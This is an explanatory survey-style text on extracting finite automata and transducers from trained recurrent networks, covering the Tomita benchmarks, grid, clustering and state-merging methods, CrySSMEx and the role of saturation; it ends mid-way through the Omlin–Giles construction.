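# Extracting finite automata and executable code from trained recurrent networks

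## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what extraction tries to do

Automaton extraction replaces a trained recurrent neural network with a finite state machine that does the same job. Both read a sequence one symbol at a time, but the network keeps its memory in a vector of numbers, while the machine's memory is always one of a fixed list of states. A person can draw a machine with five states and check it by hand, but can't do this for a network whose memory is a vector of a hundred real numbers. Researchers have worked on extraction since the early 1990s, at first with networks of a few units trained on small artificial languages.

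### The network and the automaton

A recurrent neural network (RNN) applies the same function after every input symbol. At step t it reads a symbol x_t and updates its hidden state h_t, the vector of numbers it carries from one symbol to the next. Starting from a fixed vector h_0, it computes h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) and y_t = g(h_t), where f updates the hidden state and g computes the output from it. In one of the simplest designs, the Elman network of 1990, f multiplies the symbol's vector and the old hidden state by two learned weight matrices, adds a learned constant vector, and squeezes each entry of the result into the range from −1 to 1. The LSTM and the GRU, later designs with gates that control what enters and leaves the memory, also compute h_t and y_t from an f and a g. Many extraction methods need only this form. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and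 counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) treats f and g as black boxes and extracts automata from both LSTMs and GRUs.

If g returns only "accept" or "reject", the network defines a language, the set of strings it accepts. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) also defines a language. It consists of a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA classifies a string by beginning in the start state, following one transition per symbol, and accepting if the last state is an accepting one.

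The standard first example is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The automaton has the alphabet {0, 1} and two states, "even" and "odd". The start state is "even" and the only accepting state is "odd". A 0 leaves the state as it is, and a 1 switches to the other state. On the string 1011, the automaton goes from even to odd, stays at odd, goes back to even and ends at odd, so it accepts.

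An RNN for parity can be written by hand with a single number as its hidden state, starting at h_0 = 0 and updating by h_t = |h_{t-1} − x_t|. The hidden state is then always exactly 0 or 1, matching the two states of the parity automaton. Trained networks are not this simple. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 recurrent units on parity, so its hidden state had 100 numbers for a task that needs one bit. Weiss and colleagues point out that such a network is already a deterministic automaton in a loose sense, since it has a start state, a transition function and a label for every state. But its states are vectors of real numbers, and there may be infinitely many of them. Extraction looks for a finite automaton that can be used in its place.

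### When two strings reach the same state

An automaton for parity only has to track whether the number of 1s it has read is odd. More generally, a continuation w separates two strings u and v if exactly one of uw and vw belongs to the language. If some continuation separates u and v, any correct machine must be in different states after reading them; otherwise, it can use the same state for both. For parity, 1 and 0111 are equivalent in this sense, but the empty continuation separates 1 from 11.

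This relation sorts all strings into classes, which form an automaton with one state per class. From the class of u, the symbol a leads to the class of ua. This is well defined, because if some w separated ua from va, then aw would separate u from v. The start state is the class of the empty string, and a class is accepting if its members are in the language. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a language has a finite automaton exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that this number is the size of the smallest DFA. No DFA for the language can have fewer states, because two strings that reach the same state are accepted or rejected together whatever suffix follows, and so fall in the same class. The states of a DFA with exactly that many states must match the classes one for one, so the minimal DFA is unique up to the names of its states.

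Minimization converts any DFA into the smallest DFA that accepts the same language. It first deletes the states that no string reaches, then splits the remaining states into accepting and rejecting groups. Whenever some symbol sends two members of a group to different groups, it splits that group, and it repeats this until no more splits are needed. Each remaining group becomes one state. For example, suppose a machine counts 1s modulo four and accepts on counts one and three. The first split gives the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A 1 always leads from one group to the other and a 0 leaves the state unchanged, so no further split occurs, and the four states collapse into the two-state parity automaton.

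Minimizing an automaton does not change its decision on any string. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, contrast this with merging states based on a sample, which guarantees the same decisions only on that sample. Because minimization preserves every decision, it cannot correct mistakes. Extraction methods tend to produce many more states than necessary at first, and minimization removes the redundant ones but not those that result from errors.

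### The Tomita languages

Most extraction experiments use seven regular languages over two symbols (a regular language is one that some DFA recognizes). Masaru Tomita introduced them in 1982 to test a method for building automata from examples. The minimal DFAs for these languages are known, so an experimenter can compare the extracted machine with them.

| Language | Strings it contains | Minimal DFA without the dead end | Minimal DFA with the dead end |
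|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | The block 10, repeated any number of times | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s directly followed by an odd run of 0s | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 4 | 5 |

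There are two columns of sizes because papers count differently. In five of the seven languages a string can go wrong beyond repair: once 000 has appeared, nothing that follows will put the string into language 4. A complete DFA needs a rejecting state for this, one that leads only back to itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, call it a "garbage state". Weiss and colleagues leave it out of their drawings, and Merrill and Tsilivis leave it out of their counts. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, include it. Languages 5 and 6 have no dead end, since the right continuation can rescue any string, and there the counts agree. (Wang and colleagues put the range at three to six states, which fits neither way of counting.)

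The languages also differ in how many strings they contain. Languages 1 and 2 each contain only one of the 1,024 strings of length ten, so a machine that rejects everything would be right on 99.9 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues class languages 1, 2 and 7 as extremely unbalanced, 5 and 6 as roughly balanced, and 3 and 4 as in between. A high score on random strings therefore means little unless the test includes a good share of accepted ones. Koul and colleagues drew equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings.

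### Three questions about an extracted machine

An extracted automaton can be judged by its accuracy (whether it recognizes the true language), its fidelity (whether it gives the same answers as the network), and whether its states correspond to the network's hidden states. It can do well on one of these and badly on another, but papers have often reported a single number as if it measured all three.

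When the network is perfect, accuracy and fidelity coincide, and early studies mostly used networks that had learned their task well. Henrik Jacobsson, reviewing the field in his doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Two results from Koul and colleagues in 2018 show why the distinction matters. They trained a small network on each Tomita language, encoded its hidden state in a limited number of three-valued units, and extracted a machine. On language 5 the network scored 100 per cent. With 8 code units the machine had 115 states after minimization and scored 96 per cent, and with 16 units it had the correct 4 states. The 115-state machine's errors came from the extraction, because the network made none on the test. On language 6 the network and the machine with 16 code units both scored 99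 per cent, but the machine had 11 states after minimization (down from 518), while the language needs only 3. The extra states most likely record the network's own mistakes, but the equal scores do not prove this, because the network and the machine may be wrong on different strings.

Wang and colleagues found that some extracted DFAs were more accurate than their source networks on long strings, including some DFAs that were incorrect. A network's hidden state can drift as the string grows longer, but a small automaton's state does not. Each string that the DFA classifies correctly and the network misclassifies counts toward the DFA's accuracy but against its fidelity to the network.

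More recent work reports accuracy and fidelity separately. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) recovered minimal-size machines for all seven languages, each with 100 per cent fidelity. Their network for language 6 was 99.89 per cent accurate. If the three-state machine for that language is correct, it must disagree with the network wherever the network errs, so the fidelity test presumably contained none of those strings. Fidelity is always estimated on a sample, which can easily miss rare errors.

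The question about hidden states is harder because even perfect fidelity does not answer it. Suppose one parity network keeps a single bit, while another counts the 1s modulo four and reports whether the count is odd. They agree on every string and have the same minimal DFA. The two-state machine fully describes the first network's memory, but it omits distinctions the second network keeps, such as the one between counts of one and three. The second network has redundant states, which are distinct internal states that produce the same outputs on every continuation. A method that uses only outputs cannot detect them. The procedure that van Rossem and Saxe use would find them, because it treats two strings as one state only when the network assigns both the same hidden vector. Strings with the same vector always produce the same outputs on every continuation, so merging them does not change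 the network's behavior.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a correspondence between recurrent networks and finite automata. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN which robustly models a regular language must organize its state space to correspond to the automaton. The robustness condition is important, and a network that merely scores well on a test set may not meet it. Formally, the question is whether there is a state map, a function from hidden states to automaton states under which the network's update and the automaton's transition agree.

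### Why people extract, and how Jacobsson sorted the methods

Jacobsson listed four possible goals of extraction, and different measures suit different goals. One is to understand what the network learned. Koul and colleagues applied their method to networks that played Atari games. In the three-state machine they obtained for Pong, the next state depended only on the observation and not on the current state, so the player used no memory. Their Bowling player ignored the screen and ran through a fixed series of moves. Another goal is to find errors. Weiss and colleagues extracted large, complicated DFAs from networks with perfect training and test scores on simple languages, and used them to produce strings that the networks misclassified. A third is verification, which Slimi and colleagues name as a motive alongside interpretability, since one can check a finite machine exhaustively against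 a requirement. The fourth is to use the machine in place of the network. For example, the recent paper *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* describes an RNN designed and trained to make extraction easier. The extracted machine is a transducer, an automaton that writes an output string as it reads its input.

Jacobsson considers accuracy the right measure for this last goal, and a machine that is more accurate than its network is welcome. Fidelity is likely to matter more for the other goals, because a machine that doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes can't help someone find them. Comprehensibility may matter even more in some cases, because a faithful machine with thousands of states explains little.

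The first taxonomy made specifically for these methods came in Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which the survey chapters of the thesis repeat in very similar form. ("Rules" here are mostly the transitions of a state machine.) Most of the methods that Jacobsson surveyed follow a common recipe. They divide the continuous space of hidden states into a finite number of regions, feed the network strings and record which regions it visits and what it outputs, build a machine from the observed transitions, and often minimize it. The review classifies methods by

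- the type of rule, i.e. whether the machine is deterministic, nondeterministic or stochastic, whether its output depends on the state alone or also on the current symbol, and whether it gives a single verdict or a sequence of outputs;
- quantization, the way the method divides the space of hidden states;
- state generation, which is either a search that tries every symbol from every region or a sampling of the states that the network visits on real data;
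- the type of network and the domain on which the method has run.

Jacobsson also drew on a taxonomy that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published in 1995 for neural networks in general. It supplies the terms accuracy, fidelity, consistency (whether different networks trained on one task yield equivalent rules) and comprehensibility. It also classifies methods by how far they look inside the network. This criterion did little to separate methods at the time, since Jacobsson knew of only one method for recurrent networks, by Vahed and Omlin, that used inputs and outputs alone. It separates them much better now that extraction by queries is common. The list of rule types has also grown, notably with weighted automata, which compute a number for each string.

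The methods varied most in quantization. Jacobsson counted eight techniques for it, found no study that compared them, and judged it perhaps the most critical part of the procedure. The thesis also argues that the usual standard for a good clustering, compact and well-separated groups of points, is the wrong one here. Two hidden states belong in the same region if the network behaves alike from both of them, even if they are not close together.

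## Dividing the hidden states into regions: grids, clusters and state merging

The space of hidden states has one dimension for each unit of the network, and a method that extracts an automaton from them must reduce this space to a finite set of states. The earliest methods divided it with a fixed grid. Later methods either clustered the hidden states that the network visits, or started with an automaton that memorizes a sample of strings and merged states that the network represents similarly.

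### Cutting each unit's range into intervals

Giles, Miller and colleagues described the grid method in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), and Omlin and Giles gave a fuller account in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). Their networks were second-order RNNs, in which each unit's new value depends on products of an old hidden value and an input value. With one input unit per symbol, each symbol in effect has its own weight matrix. A sigmoid keeps every hidden value between 0 and 1, so the hidden state of a network with N units is a point in an N-dimensional cube. One of the units also serves as the output, and the network accepts a string if that unit's final value is above 0.5.

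The method cuts the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which divides the cube into q^N cells. With q = 2, a cell records only whether each unit is above or below 0.5. A network of 8 units then has 2^8 = 256 cells, and a network of 100 units has 2^100, or about 10^30. Nobody could list the cells of the larger network, so the algorithm explores only those that the network enters:

1. The cell containing the initial hidden state becomes the first state of the automaton. It is accepting if the output unit is above 0.5.
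2. From that hidden state, the algorithm feeds the network each symbol of the alphabet and notes which cell the network moves to.
3. A cell that is new becomes a new state, and the hidden vector that reached it first becomes its representative. If the cell is already known, the algorithm records the transition and explores no further along that path.
4. The algorithm repeats step 2 from each new representative, in the order of discovery, until every state has a transition for every symbol.
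5. Standard minimization then removes the redundant states.

Omlin and Giles give the example of a network with two hidden units that has learned to reject any string containing 000. Setting q = 3 divides each unit's range into three intervals, which gives nine cells. From the starting cell, one symbol leads back to the same cell and the other to a second. The second cell leads to a third and a fourth, and the search finds two more before every transition is known. Minimizing the resulting six-state automaton gives the language's minimal automaton.

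The algorithm's weak point is that it represents each cell by the first hidden vector to reach it. Two vectors in the same cell may move to different cells on the same symbol, but the algorithm follows only the representative and does not detect the conflict. The search therefore always yields a deterministic machine with no missing transitions, which Jacobsson counts in its favour, but that machine can be wrong. The labels have the same problem. When q is odd, the middle interval of the output unit is centred on 0.5, so one cell can contain both accepting and rejecting hidden states, and the representative determines the label for the whole cell. Exploring the symbols in a different order can therefore change the machine, although Omlin and Giles found that minimization usually removed the difference.

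### Choosing among the machines for different q

Each value of q can give a different machine, and the network alone does not determine which is best. Giles and colleagues extracted machines from several networks at several values of q and chose the small machine that appeared most often. They tested this method on the language of a randomly generated ten-state automaton that they had not looked at. They trained two networks with 10 hidden units and two with 6 on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three of the four learned the training set. The same ten-state machine appeared at q = 2 for one of the 10-unit networks and at q = 2, 3 and 4 for the 6-unit network that had learned the training set. The machines for other values of q all differed from one another and usually had more than 100 states. The ten-state machine was exactly right, while the networks usually misclassified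 a little under 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols.

Giles and colleagues also extracted machines while a 4-unit network was still learning Tomita 4. The number of states started small, rose, and then settled at four for every q once the network had learned the language. Agreement across values of q was therefore a sign that the network had finished learning.

Omlin and Giles chose q by raising it from 2 and stopping at the first machine that classified every training string correctly. To test this rule, they trained 25 networks of eight units on each of five training sets, of 50 to 1,000 strings, for another random ten-state language. They extracted a machine from every network for each q from 2 to 10 and discarded machines that got any training string wrong. The table gives average error rates against the true language.

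| Training strings | Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent machine | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | Length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | All up to length 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | Length 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | All up to length 15 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 38.54% |
| 50 | Length 1,000 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

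With enough training data, the smallest consistent machine was far better than both the network and the machines from finer grids. With 50 strings, all the machines were wrong about 40 per cent of the time, and choosing the smallest consistent one made no difference. Omlin and Giles attribute the pattern to overfitting, arguing that a large machine fits the training strings without capturing the structure of the language.

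These figures measure accuracy, and Omlin and Giles did not report how often each machine agreed with its network. On strings of length 1,000, the larger machines erred about as often as the networks did (4.41 against 4.59 per cent, and 24.93 against 25.89). The finer grids may have captured the networks' actual drift on long strings, which the rule then discarded, but the similar rates could also come from errors on different strings. Either way, the rule works well for learning the language, but its value for learning about the network is doubtful.

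### Clustering the hidden states

A grid's cells don't depend on where the hidden states lie, so a grid can cut a tight group of points in half or put two separate groups into one cell. In clustering, the experimenter runs the network on a set of strings, records the hidden state after every symbol, and groups the recorded vectors with an algorithm. Jacobsson's survey traces the use of k-means for this purpose to Zeng, Goodman and Smyth in 1993. The k-means algorithm places k centres among the points, then alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points, until nothing changes. Tiňo and Šajda used a self-organizing map in 1995, which also has a fixed number of centres but links them in a set pattern, so that moving one centre also moves its neighbours. In both methods, a region consists of the points nearest to one centre, and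 the number of regions doesn't depend on the number of units, as it does with a grid.

Labels and transitions for the clusters usually come from majority votes. The version that Merrill and Tsilivis used as a baseline is typical. The start state is the cluster that contains the hidden state after a start-of-string marker. A cluster is accepting if the network accepts at a majority of its points. The transition from a cluster on a given symbol goes to the cluster where the network most often landed after reading that symbol from one of the recorded points. If 90 visits to cluster A followed by a 1 lead to cluster B and 10 lead to cluster C, the machine goes from A to B on a 1 and does not represent the 10 moves to C.

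Votes are necessary because recorded data can contain conflicts, which the grid search avoids by looking at only one vector per cell. Recorded data can also have gaps, where the network never read a particular symbol from a particular cluster. In 1998, Schellhammer and colleagues extracted machines from a network trained on natural-language data and sent all missing transitions to a "rescue state". Zeng and colleagues avoided both problems by searching from the cluster centres, but a centre is an average, and the network's hidden state may never equal it.

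Recorded data has the advantage of covering only what the network does in practice. In 2003, Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke tested the grid search on a network that predicts the next letter in sequences built from "ba", "dii" and "guuu". The search tried every letter from every state, including letters that could never come next, so it produced many states that the network never entered on real sequences.

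### Wang and colleagues' evaluation

Wang and colleagues tested the k-means method on the Tomita languages in a 2017 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2018. They trained second-order networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, with ten networks per language, each starting from a different random hidden state. From every network they extracted one machine for each number of clusters K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. An extraction counted as a success only if the machine classified every test string correctly.

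The success rate was 100 per cent on language 1, 50 per cent on language 3 and 75 per cent on average over the seven languages. These rates partly reflect the range of K. A machine cannot have more states than there are clusters, and the correct automaton for language 3 has five states, so the 20 extractions with K = 3 or 4 could not have succeeded. The successful machines for languages 3, 4 and 7 had 6, 5 and 7 states, compared with 5, 4 and 5 in the textbook versions. The training strings all had at least three symbols, and the extracted machines needed extra states to reproduce this length limit.

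For five of the languages, accuracy was poor and varied considerably when K was below 8. With larger K, accuracy was high and hardly depended on the random starting state. John Kolen had warned of sensitivity to the starting state in 1994, as part of a broader objection to extraction. On language 3, networks with more than 10 hidden units yielded the correct machine over a wider range of K than smaller networks did.

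Wang and colleagues also extracted machines at different points in training. After 10 passes through the data, a network for language 3 classified 99 per cent of short strings correctly but only 9 per cent of strings of length 200, while the machine extracted from it was already perfect. For language 4, the networks after 40 to 70 passes were perfect on short strings but right on fewer than 1 per cent of the long ones, and the extracted machines again made no errors. (The published table labels these figures as errors, but the text treats them as accuracies.) For language 5, the network scored between 29 and 63 per cent on short strings up to 750 passes, and the machine scored 67 per cent. From 800 passes on, both were perfect. Clustering can apparently correct for drift on long inputs when the network's hidden states already form the right groups, but it doesn't help before those groups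 exist.

The incorrect machines that beat their networks on long strings did so partly because of the test set. They came from networks with only 9 units, trained on languages 3 and 4. On short strings the networks were perfect, while the machines scored 93 and 98 per cent. As strings get longer, a growing share of them falls outside the language, and the faulty machines rejected most of the strings that a correct one would reject. Their scores therefore rose with length, so the comparison is weak evidence that the machines had learned anything the networks had not.

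### Regions that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose that on some symbol the network moves from group S1 to group S3, and from group S2 to group S4. If K is too small, S1 and S2 may end up in one cluster, which then leads to both S3 and S4. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes a deterministic network look nondeterministic. The majority vote keeps only one of the two transitions, so any string that depends on the other may be misclassified. Minimization cannot repair this, because it only merges states and the machine needs an additional one.

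Having too many regions does less harm as long as each has the right label and transitions, because minimization then merges the duplicates. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the extra clusters mostly held a few outlying points and were merged in this way. But when a region holds only a handful of points, its votes are based on very little evidence, and some symbols may never follow it in the data. A duplicate with one wrong transition is no longer equivalent to the original, so minimization doesn't remove it. Giles and colleagues, for example, obtained machines with more than 100 states from a ten-state language.

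Standard measures of clustering quality give only limited help in choosing K. Wang and colleagues computed the silhouette coefficient, which compares points' closeness to their own cluster with their closeness to the next one. It was poor when K was below 6 and then barely changed, so it was useful for ruling out values that were too small but not for choosing among the rest. It also measures compactness, which Jacobsson argued is the wrong thing to measure.

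### Splitting only where predictions fail: CrySSMEx

Jacobsson's own method is CrySSMEx, the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor, which takes up the second part of the 2006 thesis. It begins with a single region covering the whole space and divides a region only when the machine's predictions from it are ambiguous. Its data are recorded events, each consisting of a hidden state, the symbol read, the output and the next hidden state. One round goes as follows:

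1. Build a machine from the current regions, with the observed frequencies as probabilities.
2. Check for each region whether the region and the next symbol together determine the output. If they do not, take the symbol that leaves the most uncertainty, measured by entropy (which is zero when the outcome is certain). Sort the hidden states recorded with that symbol by the output that followed, and put a new centre at the average of each group. The region splits between these centres.
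3. If the output is certain but the next region is not, do the same, sorting by the next region.
4. Merge any regions that no recorded continuation tells apart.

The rounds continue until every transition is certain. Merging applies the idea behind the minimal DFA to the recorded evidence. The merged regions need not touch, so one state can cover several separate pieces of the space, which a single grid cell or k-means cluster cannot do.

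In one example, the network reads "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. It can predict the vowels but not which consonant comes next, so Jacobsson treated "some consonant" as a single output. With all hidden states in one region, the extracted machine already predicts correctly after b, d, g and a. But after an i, the output is another i half the time and a consonant the other half, and after a u it is another u about 70 per cent of the time. The letter i leaves the most uncertainty, so the first round splits the hidden states recorded with an i according to whether another i or a consonant followed. The second round does the same for u, which makes every output certain. The next region after a u remains uncertain until a third round resolves it.

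Jacobsson also tried CrySSMEx on harder cases, including 100 networks with two hidden units each that had learned to predict strings of n copies of a followed by n copies of b. No finite automaton handles this language for all n, but the recorded strings stopped at n = 10, and for every network CrySSMEx extracted an eleven-state machine that matched the network on those strings. The grid needed at least 40 × 40 cells before its machine behaved like the network, and that machine had between 25 and 70 states. CrySSMEx also reduced an untrained network of 1,000 hidden units, with over a million small random weights, to 19 states in six rounds. This shows that the method can cope with many dimensions, though this network was easy because small weights make an RNN forget earlier inputs quickly. With larger random weights, the machine sometimes kept growing.

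A chaotic system showed the same problem more clearly. Jacobsson used a simple equation in which each new value of the state s is a·s·(1 − s), and chose values of the constant a for which s never settled into a repeating pattern. With each round, the extracted machines could predict the rises and falls of s further ahead, but their number of states grew exponentially. CrySSMEx could also get stuck when there was too little data, with each merge undoing the previous split.

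In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a variant of the method to a network trained to predict the next word in a small artificial language of 30 words. Its recurrent layer had 1,000 units with fixed random weights, and only the later layers were trained. They recorded the network on 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman" and kept only the class of the predicted word (noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" or end of sentence). The first round gave five states and the second gave seven. The five-state machine could produce grammatical chains of relative clauses of any length, although each recorded sentence contained only one relative clause. It also had a small chance of ending a sentence too early after "woman", a mistake the network never made on these sentences. Both behaviours come from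 treating different hidden states as one, so neither is evidence of what the network would do.

### Clusters and votes on real words

Most of these experiments used artificial languages. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (January 2026), Ginn, Palmer and Hulden combined clustering with splitting on demand and applied the method to real data. The tasks were inflecting words (turning "run" and a set of grammatical tags into "runs"), converting spellings into pronunciations, and normalizing historical spelling. They recorded a trained network's hidden states, clustered them with k-means and kept the most common transitions. If two conflicting transitions on the same symbol both occurred more often than a set threshold, they trained a simple classifier to separate the hidden states that led to each, and split the cluster accordingly. They dropped rarer conflicts.

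The training data alone did not cover enough transitions, so they also recorded the network on made-up inputs, such as known words with new combinations of tags. In their tests on four datasets, leaving these inputs out lowered accuracy by up to 8 points on inflection and pronunciation.

On inflection, the extracted transducers produced the right form for between 38 per cent (Tagalog) and 99 per cent (Chichewa) of test words. In all but one of the 22 languages in the results table, Swahili, they beat both versions of OSTIA, a classical algorithm that learns transducers from examples without a network. On pronunciation they scored between 6 per cent (Korean) and 60 per cent (Romanian). Pronunciation is difficult partly because the network reads from left to right, and the sound of the c in "cat" or "cent" depends on the letter after it. When the network reads the c, its hidden state does not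 yet contain information about that letter, and no choice of regions can recover it.

The machines work better as replacements for the network than as explanations of it. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer was as accurate as one that linguistics students had written by hand (86.5 per cent), but it had 280 states and theirs had 30.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

OSTIA starts from a tree that stores the training examples and merges two states whenever the merge is consistent with every example. It can therefore merge two quite different states simply because the data contain no counterexample. Merrill and Tsilivis also merged states but used the network's hidden states as additional evidence.

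State-merging methods first run the network on a sample of strings, recording its hidden state and whether it accepts after every prefix. They then build a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix, labelled as accepting or rejecting according to the network's output. For Tomita 2, the language of strings that repeat the block 10 any number of times, the sample strings 10 and 11 give four states: the empty string, 1, 10 and 11. The empty string and 10 are accepting. The tree has no loops, so it cannot accept any string that is not a prefix of a sampled string.

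The next step compares pairs of states and merges them if they pass two tests:

- both are accepting or both are rejecting;
- the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way) is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small number chosen beforehand.

The merged state takes over the transitions of both states and the hidden vector of one of them. In the example, merging 10 with the empty string creates a loop, since reading a 1 and then a 0 now leads back to the start. The machine therefore accepts 1010, 101010 and so on, none of which were in the data used to build it. Merging can leave a state with two transitions on the same symbol, in which case the machine can be converted to an equivalent DFA. Minimization then removes any redundant states. Because only one of the two hidden vectors is kept, the order of merging can affect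 the result, though Merrill and Tsilivis did not find this a problem in practice.

The method doesn't require choosing the number of states in advance, but it does require choosing κ, and Merrill and Tsilivis offer a theoretical guide. Their networks use the tanh function, which keeps each hidden value between −1 and 1. As the weights grow, the values approach −1 or 1, which is called saturation. A fully saturated network with d units has at most 2^d hidden states, the corners of a cube, so it is already a finite automaton. For a nearly saturated network, we still need to determine when two hidden vectors belong to the same corner.

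To compare directions, first scale every vector to length 1. The corners then have entries of ±1/√d, and two different corners are at least 2/√d apart, because they differ in at least one entry. Suppose each hidden vector lies within a distance ε of its own corner. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cos), so if their cosine is at least 1 − κ they are at most √(2κ) apart. Going from the first corner to its vector, across to the second vector and on to the second corner covers at most 2ε + √(2κ). If this is less than 2/√d, the two corners must be the same one. Rearranged, the condition is

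√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε).

The networks in the experiments had d = 100 units, and Merrill and Tsilivis mostly used κ = 0.01. Then √κ and 1/√d are both 0.1, so the condition becomes 0.1 < 1.414 × (0.1 − ε), which requires ε below about 0.029. This is strict, since a single unit at 0.7 uses up the entire allowance even if the other 99 sit exactly at ±1. Even with perfect saturation (ε = 0), κ would have to stay below 2/d = 0.02. Merrill and Tsilivis did not measure the saturation of their networks to set κ, because a small value followed by minimization worked well enough. The bound therefore explains why a small κ is sensible, but it does not show that the merges in their extracted machines were safe. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the merges are safe, not that all equivalent states are merged. The algorithm leaves states that behave alike but sit at different corners for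 minimization to combine.

### Results on the Tomita languages

Merrill and Tsilivis trained Elman networks until they were perfect on all seven languages. They built each prefix tree from strings of length 10, half of them members of the language and half random, and tested the machines on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. With 300 strings in the tree and κ = 0.01, they ran the extraction on five random samples and recovered the correct DFA for languages 1 to 6 every time. On language 7 the average accuracy was 99.62 per cent, and three of the five machines were exactly right. The k-means baseline with 20 clusters also recovered languages 1 to 6 but scored 57.35 per cent on language 7, where its machine shrank to a single state. Some languages needed very little data, with about 25 strings being enough for language 5.

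The result on language 7 favors state merging, but it doesn't show that k-means fails on that language in general, since Wang and colleagues used k-means to extract correct machines for it from second-order networks. Merrill and Tsilivis ran their k-means baseline with one value of k, after finding by inspection that the results were not very sensitive to it. The two studies also used different networks and recorded strings, and nobody has tested the effects of these factors separately.

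In Merrill and Tsilivis's experiments on language 2, setting κ too high, at 0.5, merged so many states that the final machine had two states and accepted only the empty string. At κ = 0.4 the machine was close to the minimal DFA. At κ = 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization reduced to the right two. The label test doesn't prevent excessive merging, because it compares only whether the network accepts the strings read so far. For example, the network rejects both 1 and 11, but it accepts 10 and rejects every extension of 11. Only the hidden vectors can distinguish the states after 1 and 11, and with a loose threshold they count as similar enough to merge.

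Slimi and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to networks that read real numbers instead of symbols. The experimenter first divides the possible inputs into classes, for instance negative numbers and the rest. Each transition of the tree is labelled with an interval of numbers, and each state has a box that encloses all the hidden vectors recorded there. The merging step compares the centres of these boxes. They tested the extended method on numerical versions of the seven Tomita languages (language 4, for example, becomes "no three negative numbers in a row") and again recovered minimal machines with full fidelity for all seven.

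The division of the inputs can also be too coarse here. If two recorded sequences fall into the same classes at every step and the network accepts one and rejects the other, no machine built on those classes can be faithful to the network. Slimi and colleagues note that one can check for this before building the tree and, if it occurs, try a finer division. They also state that merging guarantees that the final machine accepts every recorded sequence the network accepted, but the machine may accept others that the network rejects, and only testing will reveal them.

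In the grid, k-means and merging methods, the experimenter fixes q, K or κ in advance, and that value applies to the whole space, even if some parts need finer distinctions than others. CrySSMEx and the transducer method of 2026 adjust their regions, but only to fit the recorded strings, so nothing in their data separates two hidden states that differ only on unrecorded continuations. Weiss and colleagues instead search for a string on which the machine and the network disagree, and refine the partition there. All these methods do better when hidden states that behave alike also lie close together. Merrill and Tsilivis found that extracting the correct machine took less data when the network had kept training after reaching perfect accuracy.

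## How training makes hidden states discrete

A recurrent network's hidden state can take any real values, and training changes the weights in small, smooth steps, so the hidden states need not fall into tight groups. Ordinary training can still make them discrete in two ways. Growing weights push each unit towards its extreme values, and gradient descent can pull hidden vectors together when the network should give the same answers from both. Researchers have also built networks with a finite set of states by design.

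### Saturation

A tanh unit saturates as its weights grow. If its weighted input is 0.5, it outputs 0.46, and with weights ten times as large it outputs 0.9999. In the limit of infinite weights, the hidden state can only be at a corner of a cube. Merrill and Tsilivis cite earlier work by Merrill showing that simple RNNs and GRUs in this limit have the same power as finite automata. The LSTM is an exception because its memory cell has no upper limit and can count.

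Training tends to move a network's hidden vectors toward these corners. A classifier that gets every training string right can still lower its loss by giving the same answers with more confidence, and increasing its weights is an easy way to do that. Merrill and Tsilivis found that the overall size of their networks' weights grew during training. Because a real network's weights are finite, its hidden vectors only come near the corners. The small errors that remain feed into the next step, and over a long string they may die out or add up.

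### A construction that stays stable on long strings

Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed in 1996 how to write down the weights of a network that copies any given DFA and stays correct on strings of any length. The network is second-order with sigmoid units, like the ones in their extraction experiments. It has one unit for each state of the DFA and one more for the verdict. A single positive number H sets all the weights:

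- If a symbol leads from state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i for that symbol is +H.
- If a symbol leads away from state j, the weight from unit j to itself is −H, which switches the unit off.
- The weight from unit j to the verdict unit is +H if the symbol leads from state j to an accepting state, and −H otherwise.
- Every unit also receives a constant input of −H/2.

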